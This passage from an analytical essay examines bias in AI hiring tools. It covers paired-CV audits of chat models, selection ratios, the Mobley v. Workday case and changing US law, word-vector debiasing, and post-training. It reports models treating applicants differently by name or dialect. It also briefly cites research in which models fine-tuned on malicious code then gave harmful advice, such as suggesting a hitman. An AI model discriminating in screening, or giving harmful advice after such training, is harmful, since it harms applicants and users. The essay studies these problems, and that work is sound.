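| Model | Released | Candidates accepted (race test) | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
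| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
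| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early.)

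No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, but after a correction for the number of models tested, the race results for Gemini and Grok and the gender result for Gemma are no longer significant.

Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training explains the differences between models. On their account, early models reproduced the preferences in their pre-training text, later ones showed the opposite preferences, and the newest have moved towards neutrality as methods improved. OpenAI's three commercial models fit this account well, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The study also includes only one model from 2023 and tests none before post-training, so it can't separate the effect of post-training from differences in size, data or manufacturer.

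GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the task was supposedly the same. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but something other than the names may have changed between the two tests.

Even with these doubts, the table fits poorly with the reflection view. If a finished chat model passed on the associations in web text, it would probably prefer White names, given the WEAT results. Most of the later models had the opposite preference or none that Gao and colleagues could detect.

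A stereotype measured in word vectors does not necessarily show up as discrimination against the same group. On this CV-review test, most of the newer models treated Black-named applicants better than large American employers did in Kline and colleagues' experiment. A preference for Black names is still discrimination, as Gao and colleagues point out, and a White applicant who loses an interview because of it has the same complaint as a Black applicant who loses one to a preference for White names.

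### What a gap of two points means

A gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without knowing how many people are selected. Employers and regulators often use a selection ratio instead, which is the less favoured group's success rate divided by the more favoured group's.

| | White names accepted | Black names accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, as tested | 92.1% | 89.9% | 0.98 |
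| Same gap, 50% accepted | 50% | 47.9% | 0.96 |
| Same gap, 7% accepted | 7% | 4.9% | 0.70 |
| Employers in Boston and Chicago | 9.7% | 6.5% | 0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted nearly everyone, so Black applicants would have lost about one acceptance in 43 to its bias. If a stricter screen had the same gap of 2.12 points but accepted only 7% of White applicants, Black applicants would lose three in ten. US agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio of Black to White acceptance rates below 0.80 suggests adverse impact. GPT-3.5-turbo would pass that test easily, but the stricter screen would fail it.

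The middle rows are hypothetical, because nobody knows whether GPT-3.5-turbo's gap would have stayed at 2.12 points if the screen had been stricter. A stricter screen puts more candidates near the cutoff in some pools and fewer in others.

Only one result in the study would have fallen below 0.80. Claude 3 Haiku accepted about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

### Other countries, prompts and measures

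Japan is a useful test because its workplace stereotypes clearly favour men. Women hold only about 11% of managerial posts there. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, each repeated under 12 male and 12 female first names with the same common surname. The models scored every candidate from 1 to 10 for a senior job and for a clerical or nursing job in the same industry.

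Female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. GPT-4o had the strongest preference, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Llama 3.3 70B's was too small to be significant. Women had an advantage in all four jobs, with the largest for secretaries and the smallest for nurses. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender hardly changed the gap.

The setting was only partly Japanese, because the CVs came from an English-language dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models tested, rewrote them in the Japanese format. Still, a model that had learned Japanese hiring habits from text and acted on them would presumably have preferred men for finance manager.

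A CV study can find bias against men or against women depending on whether the models are asked about hiring or pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 120 CVs. They asked the models separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Women were 14% more likely to get the job and also received higher ratings, but most of the models offered them less money. Across all industries, the pay difference was less than three cents in the dollar.

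Small changes to the task also affect how many people the models hire. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked the models to give reasons, the models hired 15% to 40% fewer people. That drop alone could turn a small difference between groups' hiring rates into a large ratio.

Results on race conflict as well. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a large 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which several models scored women higher, but Black men lower, than equally qualified candidates. It also cites a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, which found that the effects of ties and of a preference for whichever option came first were about as large as the demographic effects. Gao and colleagues avoided the order problem by showing one candidate at a time, but it remains when a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank ten CVs.

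The results for chat models do not carry over to every hiring product. The models that Wilson and Caliskan tested turn CVs into vectors for searching and ranking, and an employer may use such a model to choose which CVs to pass to a chat model.

### Newer and older models

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argued that many biases grow with each generation of models. The paired CVs don't support this for hiring. Ignoring direction, the race gap averaged 2.1 points for the single model from 2023, 1.0 for the four from 2024, 0.5 for the five from 2025 and 0.9 for the four from 2026. The gap dropped after 2023 but has shown no steady trend since.

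In Wu and colleagues' game about invented villages, however, newer models sorted the groups more sharply. The two findings are compatible because the model in the game learned how each hire turned out and could build a stereotype from a few lucky results, whereas it got no feedback in the paired-CV test. Post-training could also have taught a model to be careful with names it recognises as Black or female without teaching it anything about Tufas. A company that lets a model learn from its past hires may be closer to the game than to the CV test.

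### Applicants hidden by the average

GPT-oss-120b's race gap was close to zero, with 1,382 split pairs favouring the White name and 1,421 favouring the Black one. Split pairs nevertheless accounted for a large share of the few candidates it accepted, so the small gap is weak evidence of fairness. The model accepted roughly 3,100 White-named candidates, but rejected more than 40% of them under the Black name in the same pair. The same was true the other way round. Names, or something that varied with them, changed the outcome in many cases, but the effects in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

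Part of this may be noise. Commercial services don't always return the same answer to the same question, even with randomness set to zero, and the study doesn't report any results from giving a model the same profile twice.

Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern with Indian names. They compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects, with other surnames. Each CV appeared under 80 names, and four models scored it out of 100. The type of surname had no significant effect on the scores on average. Single cases could differ widely:

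| Model and job | Protected-group surname | Score | Other surname | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b, IT | Pooja Nadar | 55 | Pooja Duraisamy | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, orthopaedic surgeon | Rahul Damor | 30 | Rahul Tiwari | 70 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, senior lawyer | Sneha Yadav | 78 | Sneha Jha | 55 |

An employer with a pass mark of 70 would have shortlisted one person in each row and rejected the other. But these examples can't show prejudice against a caste, because the researchers picked them afterwards from a very large number of scores, where anyone looking for wide gaps will find some. In the last row, the gap is also reversed.

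A second test used 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three models produced no significant differences between groups, but Nemotron produced 29. For example, it gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 85 with South Asian women's names and 78 with Hispanic men's names.

The same four models showed strong stereotypes on a different task, inventing names for people in various jobs. They gave female names to at most 0.24% of orthopaedic surgeons and at least 91% of obstetricians and gynaecologists. Surnames from the protected groups made up between 8% and 11% of the names, though these groups are about 29% of India's population. But when given a job description and a CV, the models mostly treated the groups alike, so someone who had measured only the invented names would have expected much more bias in screening.

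An arbitrary rejection is more serious for an applicant when many employers use the same software. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified person half the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand. If they all rely on one system that gives them all the same answer, the chance is one in two.

### Recruiters who follow a biased system

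Companies that sell screening software often point out that a person makes the final decision, which protects applicants only if that person would notice a biased recommendation and overrule it.

Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people follow an AI system's racial bias when choosing job candidates. In their experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI system whose racial preferences the researchers controlled. People who worked alone or with an unbiased system chose White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, the people using it favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

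Some participants followed the system's advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant. Taking an Implicit Association Test beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes about race and status, a modest gain compared with the system's influence on their choices.

The 90% is an upper limit from the most biased conditions, and the systems in the experiment were more biased than most of the models in Gao and colleagues' table. Volunteers have less at stake than a recruiter who will have to work with the person hired, but recruiters are busier, which probably makes them more inclined to accept a ranked list. The experiment is good evidence that a human reviewer isn't a safeguard by default, because the participants showed no measurable racial preference until they used the biased software.

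### "It only learned from its data" as a legal defence

American law recognises two main kinds of job discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer rejects someone because she is Black. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not the employer intends it.

A company that says its software merely learned from data is denying intent. This can work very well against a claim of disparate treatment, but it is no defense against a claim of disparate impact, which doesn't require intent, and may even help the other side.

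In the leading case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let much of Mobley's case against Workday proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). To claim disparate impact, Mobley had to allege a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal link between them. Lin counted his allegation that Workday's tools relied on biased training data as support for the causal link, along with the number and timing of his rejections. His complaint also cited Amazon's abandoned tool. Mobley's case therefore relied partly on the bias coming from the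 data, which the reflection view treats as an excuse.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She wrote that even if Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, that isn't the same as intending them.

Workday also argued that it was only a software vendor and that these laws apply to employers. Lin answered with a hypothetical tool that secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using it would have no intent because they wouldn't know, so if the vendor were exempt, nobody would be liable. She held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent when the employer hands it a traditional employer task, such as rejecting candidates. A spreadsheet company would not be liable, even if an employer used its product to filter out everyone over 40, because the employer alone decides whom to reject.

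### The Workday case since 2024

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action over age discrimination. The order, available on the legal-research site Midpage, describes an allegation that one tool can detect which protected groups an employer disfavours and then recommend their members less often. If that is true, the tool learns bias from the employers that use it, as Amazon's did.

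On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law against Workday, which had argued that the law didn't cover people outside the state applying for jobs outside it. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026), she found it enough that Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, and held that its liability doesn't depend on its customers' liability.

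She also allowed a claim that the software can detect illness or disability from indirect signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

Workday denies the allegations and says that its technology looks only at qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The applicants can't check those tests because the court had ruled three weeks earlier that attorney–client privilege protects the bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. In July, Workday failed to get an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age, although it can cite two federal appeals courts on that question.

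Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026. Workday opposes a class action that could include millions of people and wants to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored their applications. It also says the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

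That comparison could become strong evidence for Workday. But most applications everywhere end in rejection or silence, and the comparison does not yet show whether that rate was higher for protected groups where the features were on. The plaintiffs' evidence is also incomplete, since by Workday's account their expert didn't analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that any bias it may have came from web text.

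### Federal retreat and local rules

Meanwhile, the US government has turned against the kind of claim the case rests on. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact in hiring unconstitutional. In the office's view, the law forbids only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (quoted in Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News Service).

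On that reading, "it only learned from its data" would become a good defence again. A company that had absorbed a stereotype without noticing could say there was no evidence of intent. The office would also presume that selection procedures are related to the job, and ask employers to show only that a disputed practice is rational, convenient or helpful. Until now, employers have had to show that the practice served a legitimate business purpose, and an applicant could still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

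The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges, and private applicants can still sue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, has moved in the same direction. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC supported Mobley early in the case and cited its own AI guidance, which it later deleted. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw the commission's decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

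*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that, since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This comes close to outlawing the legal argument that a model only reflects the language it learned from. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, treating it as a civil-rights violation whatever the employer intended.

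New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The audits report selection ratios like those calculated above, which can hide variation as any average can. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes Stanford research in which a tool could pass an audit overall and still systematically screen out members of particular groups. A state comptroller's audit found in December 2025 that enforcement had also been weak.

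The European Union's AI Act relies more on duties for developers and less on lawsuits. It classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, so developers must assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. They must also examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design each system so that the people overseeing it stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Under rules like these, a developer who says that a bias came from the data had a duty to look for it there.

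## Correcting the text, the model or its use

A stereotype from a web page passes through an archive, a model developer and perhaps an employer before it deprives anyone of a job interview. Any of the three could try to correct it, but each has some reason to think another should do it. An early correction protects everyone who later uses the text or model, including people who would never have thought to check for stereotypes. But it also applies one choice to all of them, and a historian may need an association that an employer should not use.

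### Choosing the text

In their 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggest training systems on text with as little prejudice as possible, and using WEAT to find such text. That is practical for a small system with a narrow purpose. But leading models learn from trillions of words, more than anyone could read, so developers have to rely on automatic rules to choose the text.

One such rule is to balance the counts. Suppose a collection has 900 sentences in which a housekeeper is a woman and 100 in which the housekeeper is a man. Balancing them by deletion would remove 800 of the 1,000 sentences, and with them most of the collection's information about housekeepers. For an experiment in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues balanced text in roughly this way but deleted less than 5% of the data. Developers also have to know which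 stereotypes to look for, and balancing men and women does not correct stereotypes about age.

Filters can also do harm, as C4's word list did to African American English. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite later work by Deas and colleagues, who estimated that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training sets and attributed part of the shortage to quality and toxicity filters. The same group found that models often distort the sentiment of text in the dialect, so a filter meant to spare people insults can leave a model worse at understanding those people.

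Marin-Llobet and colleagues think cleaner data is worth having but unlikely to be enough, partly because models can form biases about groups that no text describes.

### Subtracting gender from word vectors

A small company that downloads pretrained word vectors can't change the text they were trained on, but it can edit the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed the best-known method in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, with uses such as web search in mind. In their example, someone looking for a computer science student at Carnegie Mellon University would find 127 nearly identical student pages. If the vectors place computing terms closer to male names, a search engine that relies on them could rank John's page above Mary's even if the pages differ only in the names.

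The method first needs a direction for gender. The researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have several uses, but a single direction accounted for most of the variation. Call it g, with length 1. For each word that ought to be neutral, the method subtracts the part of its vector w that lies along g, then stretches the result back to length 1:

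new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

In an invented example, two numbers represent each word. The first is gender, with negative values for female, and the second stands for everything else, so the gender direction g is (1, 0). "She" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "he" is (0.6, 0.8).

| | Vector | Similarity to "she" | Similarity to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" before | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | 0.60 |
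| "Nurse" after | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

"She" and "he" are symmetrical in this example, but real word pairs often aren't. In the Google News vectors, even "male" fell on the female side, perhaps because of phrases like "male nurse". A further step, called equalising, moves the two words of each pair so that they are equally distant from every neutral word.

Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that equalising vectors removes some useful distinctions between words. For example, English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation, meaning exempt existing cases from it, but they can't "grandmother" one, and equalised vectors lose this difference. The researchers offer a softer version for users who want to keep more of the original vectors. Someone also has to decide which words, such as "queen", are gendered by definition and should stay as they are.

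### "Fairness through blindness"

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were sceptical of this method. They describe an AI system as perceiving and then acting, and argue that debiasing gives it an incomplete picture of the world when the problem lies in how it acts. They call this "fairness through blindness", and write that "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought". Debiasing would, for example, remove the information the historian was looking for in her 1950s job advertisements.

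Bryson had raised a more political objection a month earlier. People pick up language from what they read, so software with edited word meanings could change how they talk and, to some extent, think. Newspaper editors and bodies such as the Académie française have long tried to steer language, but they do it openly. She asked whether technology companies should now set the norms, and described the method as "injected subliminal cultural change". The worry is fair, but unedited vectors also spread the norms of whoever wrote most of the web.

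Schmidt, who had earlier removed gender from word vectors with a simpler method, replied that the draft risked "absolving computer engineering of social responsibility". He argued that nobody needs a professional ethicist to see that the vectors in a job-recommendation engine should be debiased, and that telling engineers to consult ethicists before changing the vectors would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. He accepted that biased vectors have their uses and that one could correct them when they are used instead of before they are distributed, but he doubted that anyone would bother.

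The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the draft's main objection is to cleaning vectors for every purpose at once, while Schmidt's example has one purpose and an obvious standard. I think his remark about what people will bother to do is the stronger part of his reply, since most users keep whatever they download. Suppliers therefore have a reason to offer a cleaned version alongside the raw one, provided the cleaned version really is cleaner.

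### What the subtraction leaves behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender bias remained in the debiased Google News vectors. They took the 500 words that had leaned most male and the 500 that had leaned most female, leaving out words gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and about 50% for random sorting. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

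The method removes only the gender direction from word vectors that have 300 dimensions. If two words each have a component of −0.28 along that direction, it contributes only 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08, to their similarity. Removing it moves "nurse" away from "she" but leaves it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Some of what survives is harmless. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are close for a good reason. The 92.5% therefore measures how much information about gender someone could recover, and is weak evidence of harm. But Gonen and Goldberg warn that a hiring classifier trained on biased past decisions could use this information, learning to favour men from other stereotyped words even if nobody told it who was a man. The method does not even make a system blind to gender, as critics of "fairness through blindness"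 had assumed it did.

### From vectors to decisions

Removing bias from word vectors is useful only if it makes the systems built on them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made more and less biased versions of the vectors, trained systems on each version to work out whom a pronoun referred to or to detect hate speech, and compared the vectors' WEAT scores with the systems' errors. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, the correlation was moderately high in a handful of conditions and absent or negative in most.

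Part of the problem was that the tests measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for the pronoun system but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even vectors with a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun system's F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1.

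The evidence is divided on how closely a chat model's associations are linked to its behaviour. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) lists some studies that found weak links and others that found stronger links when people steer a model with prompts. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) says that the word-association test of Bai and colleagues predicts models' decisions.

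*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some of which suggest membership of the elite. For each surname, the models had to divide 100 points among more and less prestigious universities and schools. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the more prestigious institutions 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. Four of the models declined to guess whenever the prompt allowed it, but guessed when forced.

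The same models then scored candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed. In five models, including Gemini, the elite surname changed scores by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent preference for elite surnames. The correlation between a model's associations and its decisions was 0.20, but eight models are too few to estimate it precisely. The profiles also set out four kinds of relevant evidence, so the surname probably mattered less than it would on an untidy real CV.

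### Resnik's argument that bias is built in

Developers correct models mostly in post-training, and Resnik thinks this correction can't succeed. A model that closely matches human text also captures what lies behind it, including people's prejudices. Since pre-training doesn't separate definitions from social habits, whoever corrects the model afterwards has to separate things that it learned as one.

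He doubts that human feedback can do this. The raters are few and follow the developer's instructions, so they replace one set of poorly understood biases with another. Norms also change, sometimes faster than companies release models. Adjustments can have unexpected side effects, and he compares making them to squeezing a balloon. He cites Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write malicious code and found that the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting a hitman to a user fed up with her husband.

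His most technical reason is the penalty for straying from the pre-trained model. In its usual form, the training maximises

average reward − β × D(new ‖ old)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's probabilities and the old one's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If the training works perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability × e^(reward/β).

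Suppose the pre-trained model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 90% of the time, "he" 8% and "they" 2%. Raters give one point for "they" and none for the others.

| | "she" | "he" | "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Heavy penalty (β = 1) | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| Medium penalty (β = 0.25) | 43% | 4% | 53% |
| Light penalty (β = 0.1) | 0.2% | 0.02% | 99.8% |

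The penalty alone does not preserve a stereotype that raters consistently mark down, so Resnik's "cannot" is too strong on this point. But "she" stays 11 times as likely as "he" in every row because the raters scored the two equally, and any other preference that raters never notice would persist in the same way. Real training is less tidy because many answers share parameters, so changing one answer can change others, as happened for Betley and colleagues.

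### The reviewers' objections

Resnik prints a reviewer's question about how he knows that models don't learn the difference between definitions and stereotypes on their own. He concedes that he has no proof, and asks for a counter-argument or for evidence beyond the model's answers to questions, since those may hide what is happening inside it. The request is reasonable, but it leaves his claim unproven. Training that doesn't directly reward a distinction can still produce a model that makes it, if making it helps prediction.

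Others called his point obvious, arguing that no one is neutral and that post-training only replaces one set of biases with another. He largely agrees, and concludes that developers should state their moral reasoning openly instead of leaving it to small groups of technologists.

He says tests alone would not change his mind, because new problems would keep appearing as developers tested and patched a model. He contrasts this with doctors giving a new immunotherapy, who know to watch for autoimmune reactions because they understand how the treatment works.

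He proposes building models that separate a word's stable meaning from what its usual contexts convey. Developers could then prevent certain inferences from drawing on those contexts. He offers no design, accepts that such models might be less useful for a while, and notes that earlier AI built on hand-written knowledge had its own failures. He also grants that his conclusion could change for models trained on selected text or on evidence other than text. This is a large concession for someone who calls bias inevitable, because it ties the problem to how models are currently trained.

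### Stereotypes beneath polite answers

The best-known evidence for Resnik's position is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed models texts in African American English and in standard English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. The models associated African American English with more negative traits. They also assigned its speakers lower-status jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. Training with human feedback had not corrected these judgements in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although both models answered favourably when asked directly about African Americans.

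Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test on somewhat newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. Each rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias remained, and it grew when the prompt showed both versions of a tweet together. It grew again when the prompt named the dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found the opposite. Paid annotators wrote the standard versions, so some pairs may differ in tone as well as dialect.

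Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both tweets in a pair the same score. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently in side-by-side comparison, which is what a recruiter requests when asking a chatbot to rank applicants.

Haq and Saldías show how closely safety training can depend on particular words. They sent two open models the same requests with either a statement such as "I'm Black Male" or an instruction in dialect. The models refused more often when given the statement. When given the dialect, they almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the reference text but less sanitised. Dialect speakers got franker answers here, so a hidden difference in treatment isn't always a disadvantage.

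Bai and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which did well on direct questions still showed bias on 15 of 21 stereotypes in a word-association test. Apsel and Jones tested later models on those 15 stereotypes, with and without written reasoning before the answer (*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). A score of zero means no bias, and 1 is the maximum. For example, a model that pairs "Ben" with six of seven career words and "Julia" with five of seven family words scores 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.57.

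| | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different OpenAI models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Reasoning did not weaken harmless associations, such as the slightly negative connotation of the word "cause". The GPT and Claude models seem to have learned something specific about stereotypes, which they apply when they can reason before answering. This is close to the combination of habit and explicit rule that Bryson wanted, and whether a model has it evidently depends on the developer.

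Positive text can also contain stereotypes. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three models write life stories as African American speakers. On average, the models' sentences were at least as positive as those in real interviews, and GPT-4o-mini's were much more positive. But when the researchers read ten stories from each model, they repeatedly found absent fathers, dangerous streets and escape through basketball or the army.

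### Where post-training reaches decisions

Marin-Llobet and colleagues believe that the associations that remain after post-training drive a model's decisions. Several researchers have tested this by comparing a model before and after post-training.

*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* covers 77 models. When completing sentences that began "We are", nearly all the models without post-training favoured their own group, but only some of the post-trained models did. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that post-training made models between 1.1% and 1.5% more likely to call back Black and female job applicants. In eight of ten models, it also made decisions less favourable to older applicants.

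*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) likewise compares versions of the same models, and finds that post-training makes them more favourable to women and Black candidates and less favourable to disabled candidates. The paper also finds that post-training shifted the models' internal representations of gender and race towards higher odds of hiring, and that of disability towards lower odds.

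These results indicate that post-training changes models' decisions and what underlies them, not just their tone. The change in decisions is consistent with the reversal that Gao and colleagues found across model generations. But the effects are uneven. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) finds that instruction training raised the expertise of models' answers while mostly leaving demographic groups in the same order. Bias by race and gender, which developers test for most, moved in the direction expected of a correction, sometimes past neutral, while bias against older and disabled applicants got worse. My calculation with the nurse predicts that a neglected stereotype will survive, but not that it will grow, so something in post-training must be adding to the bias against these applicants, though nobody seems to have identified what.

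### Rules at the point of use

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that remedies must fit the application. A university can decide how far fairness should outweigh prediction in its admissions, but no one can answer that question for word vectors in general.

The simplest rule is to hide names, which may help even though other details can still reveal a candidate's group. In the Chilean study, Qwen 3.7 Max gave candidates with elite and common surnames almost the same scores, but both scored about three points lower than when no surname was shown. Candidates with rare surnames scored nearly six points lower than when no surname was shown. A comparison of only elite and common surnames would have missed these drops.

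Other rules concern how people put the question to the model. The dialect results suggest scoring applicants one at a time, and those of Apsel and Jones suggest switching on reasoning, at least for GPT and Claude models. Google's paired translations are also such a rule, since the model no longer has to output a single gender. These rules take little effort and don't change the historian's vectors. But they depend on the model, so an employer's rule may stop working when the supplier changes the model.

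### Who owes the correction

| | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| The archive | Which pages it collects and keeps, and how it describes them | What developers filter out or train on |
| The developer | The choice of text, post-training, testing, and what it tells customers | Most of what customers do with the model |
| The organisation using the tool | The task, the details each application shows, the pass mark, and whether to use the tool at all | What the model has learned |

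A model's stereotypes may well come from its data, but that excuses only people who could not have known about them or could not have done anything about them. Since 2017, nobody in this chain can plausibly claim not to have known.

The case for leaving the text uncorrected is strongest for web archives. People use them to study hate speech and couldn't do so properly if the archives were cleaned, and an archive doesn't itself make decisions about people, such as whether to reject an application. Its maintainers should still describe its contents honestly, so that developers don't mistake it for a neutral sample of humanity.

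Developers have a much weaker excuse. They chose the text, and also the examples and ratings used to train the model further. Where post-training itself made a model biased against older applicants, the excuse is false. Marin-Llobet and colleagues want developers to share liability with users, as a maker of mouldy drywall shares liability with the builder, and to bear more of it if they fail to disclose a bias. The comparison is imperfect because mould is bad in any wall, while an association can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. It fits best where the use is easy to foresee, as with CV screening.

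They also propose a public register of biases, a tax on biased models, and a rule that new models may not be more biased than old ones. One of the three owns shares in a company that works on debiasing. The rule on new models would be awkward to apply to a model that had become fairer to women but less fair to disabled people. Their request for access to models at each stage of training looks more useful, because outsiders could see which biases came from the web and which came later.

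An employer can't retrain the model, but it can run the same CV through the tool under two names, which requires no access to the model's internals. It is also the only party that knows the pass mark and rejects applicants. Courts are still deciding how much of this is a legal duty. An employer would need about 1,000 pairs of CVs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12 points, and a firm that hires ten people a year is unlikely to run a test that large. The vendor could run it once for all its customers and publish the result, and the firm could refuse to buy the tool until the vendor does.
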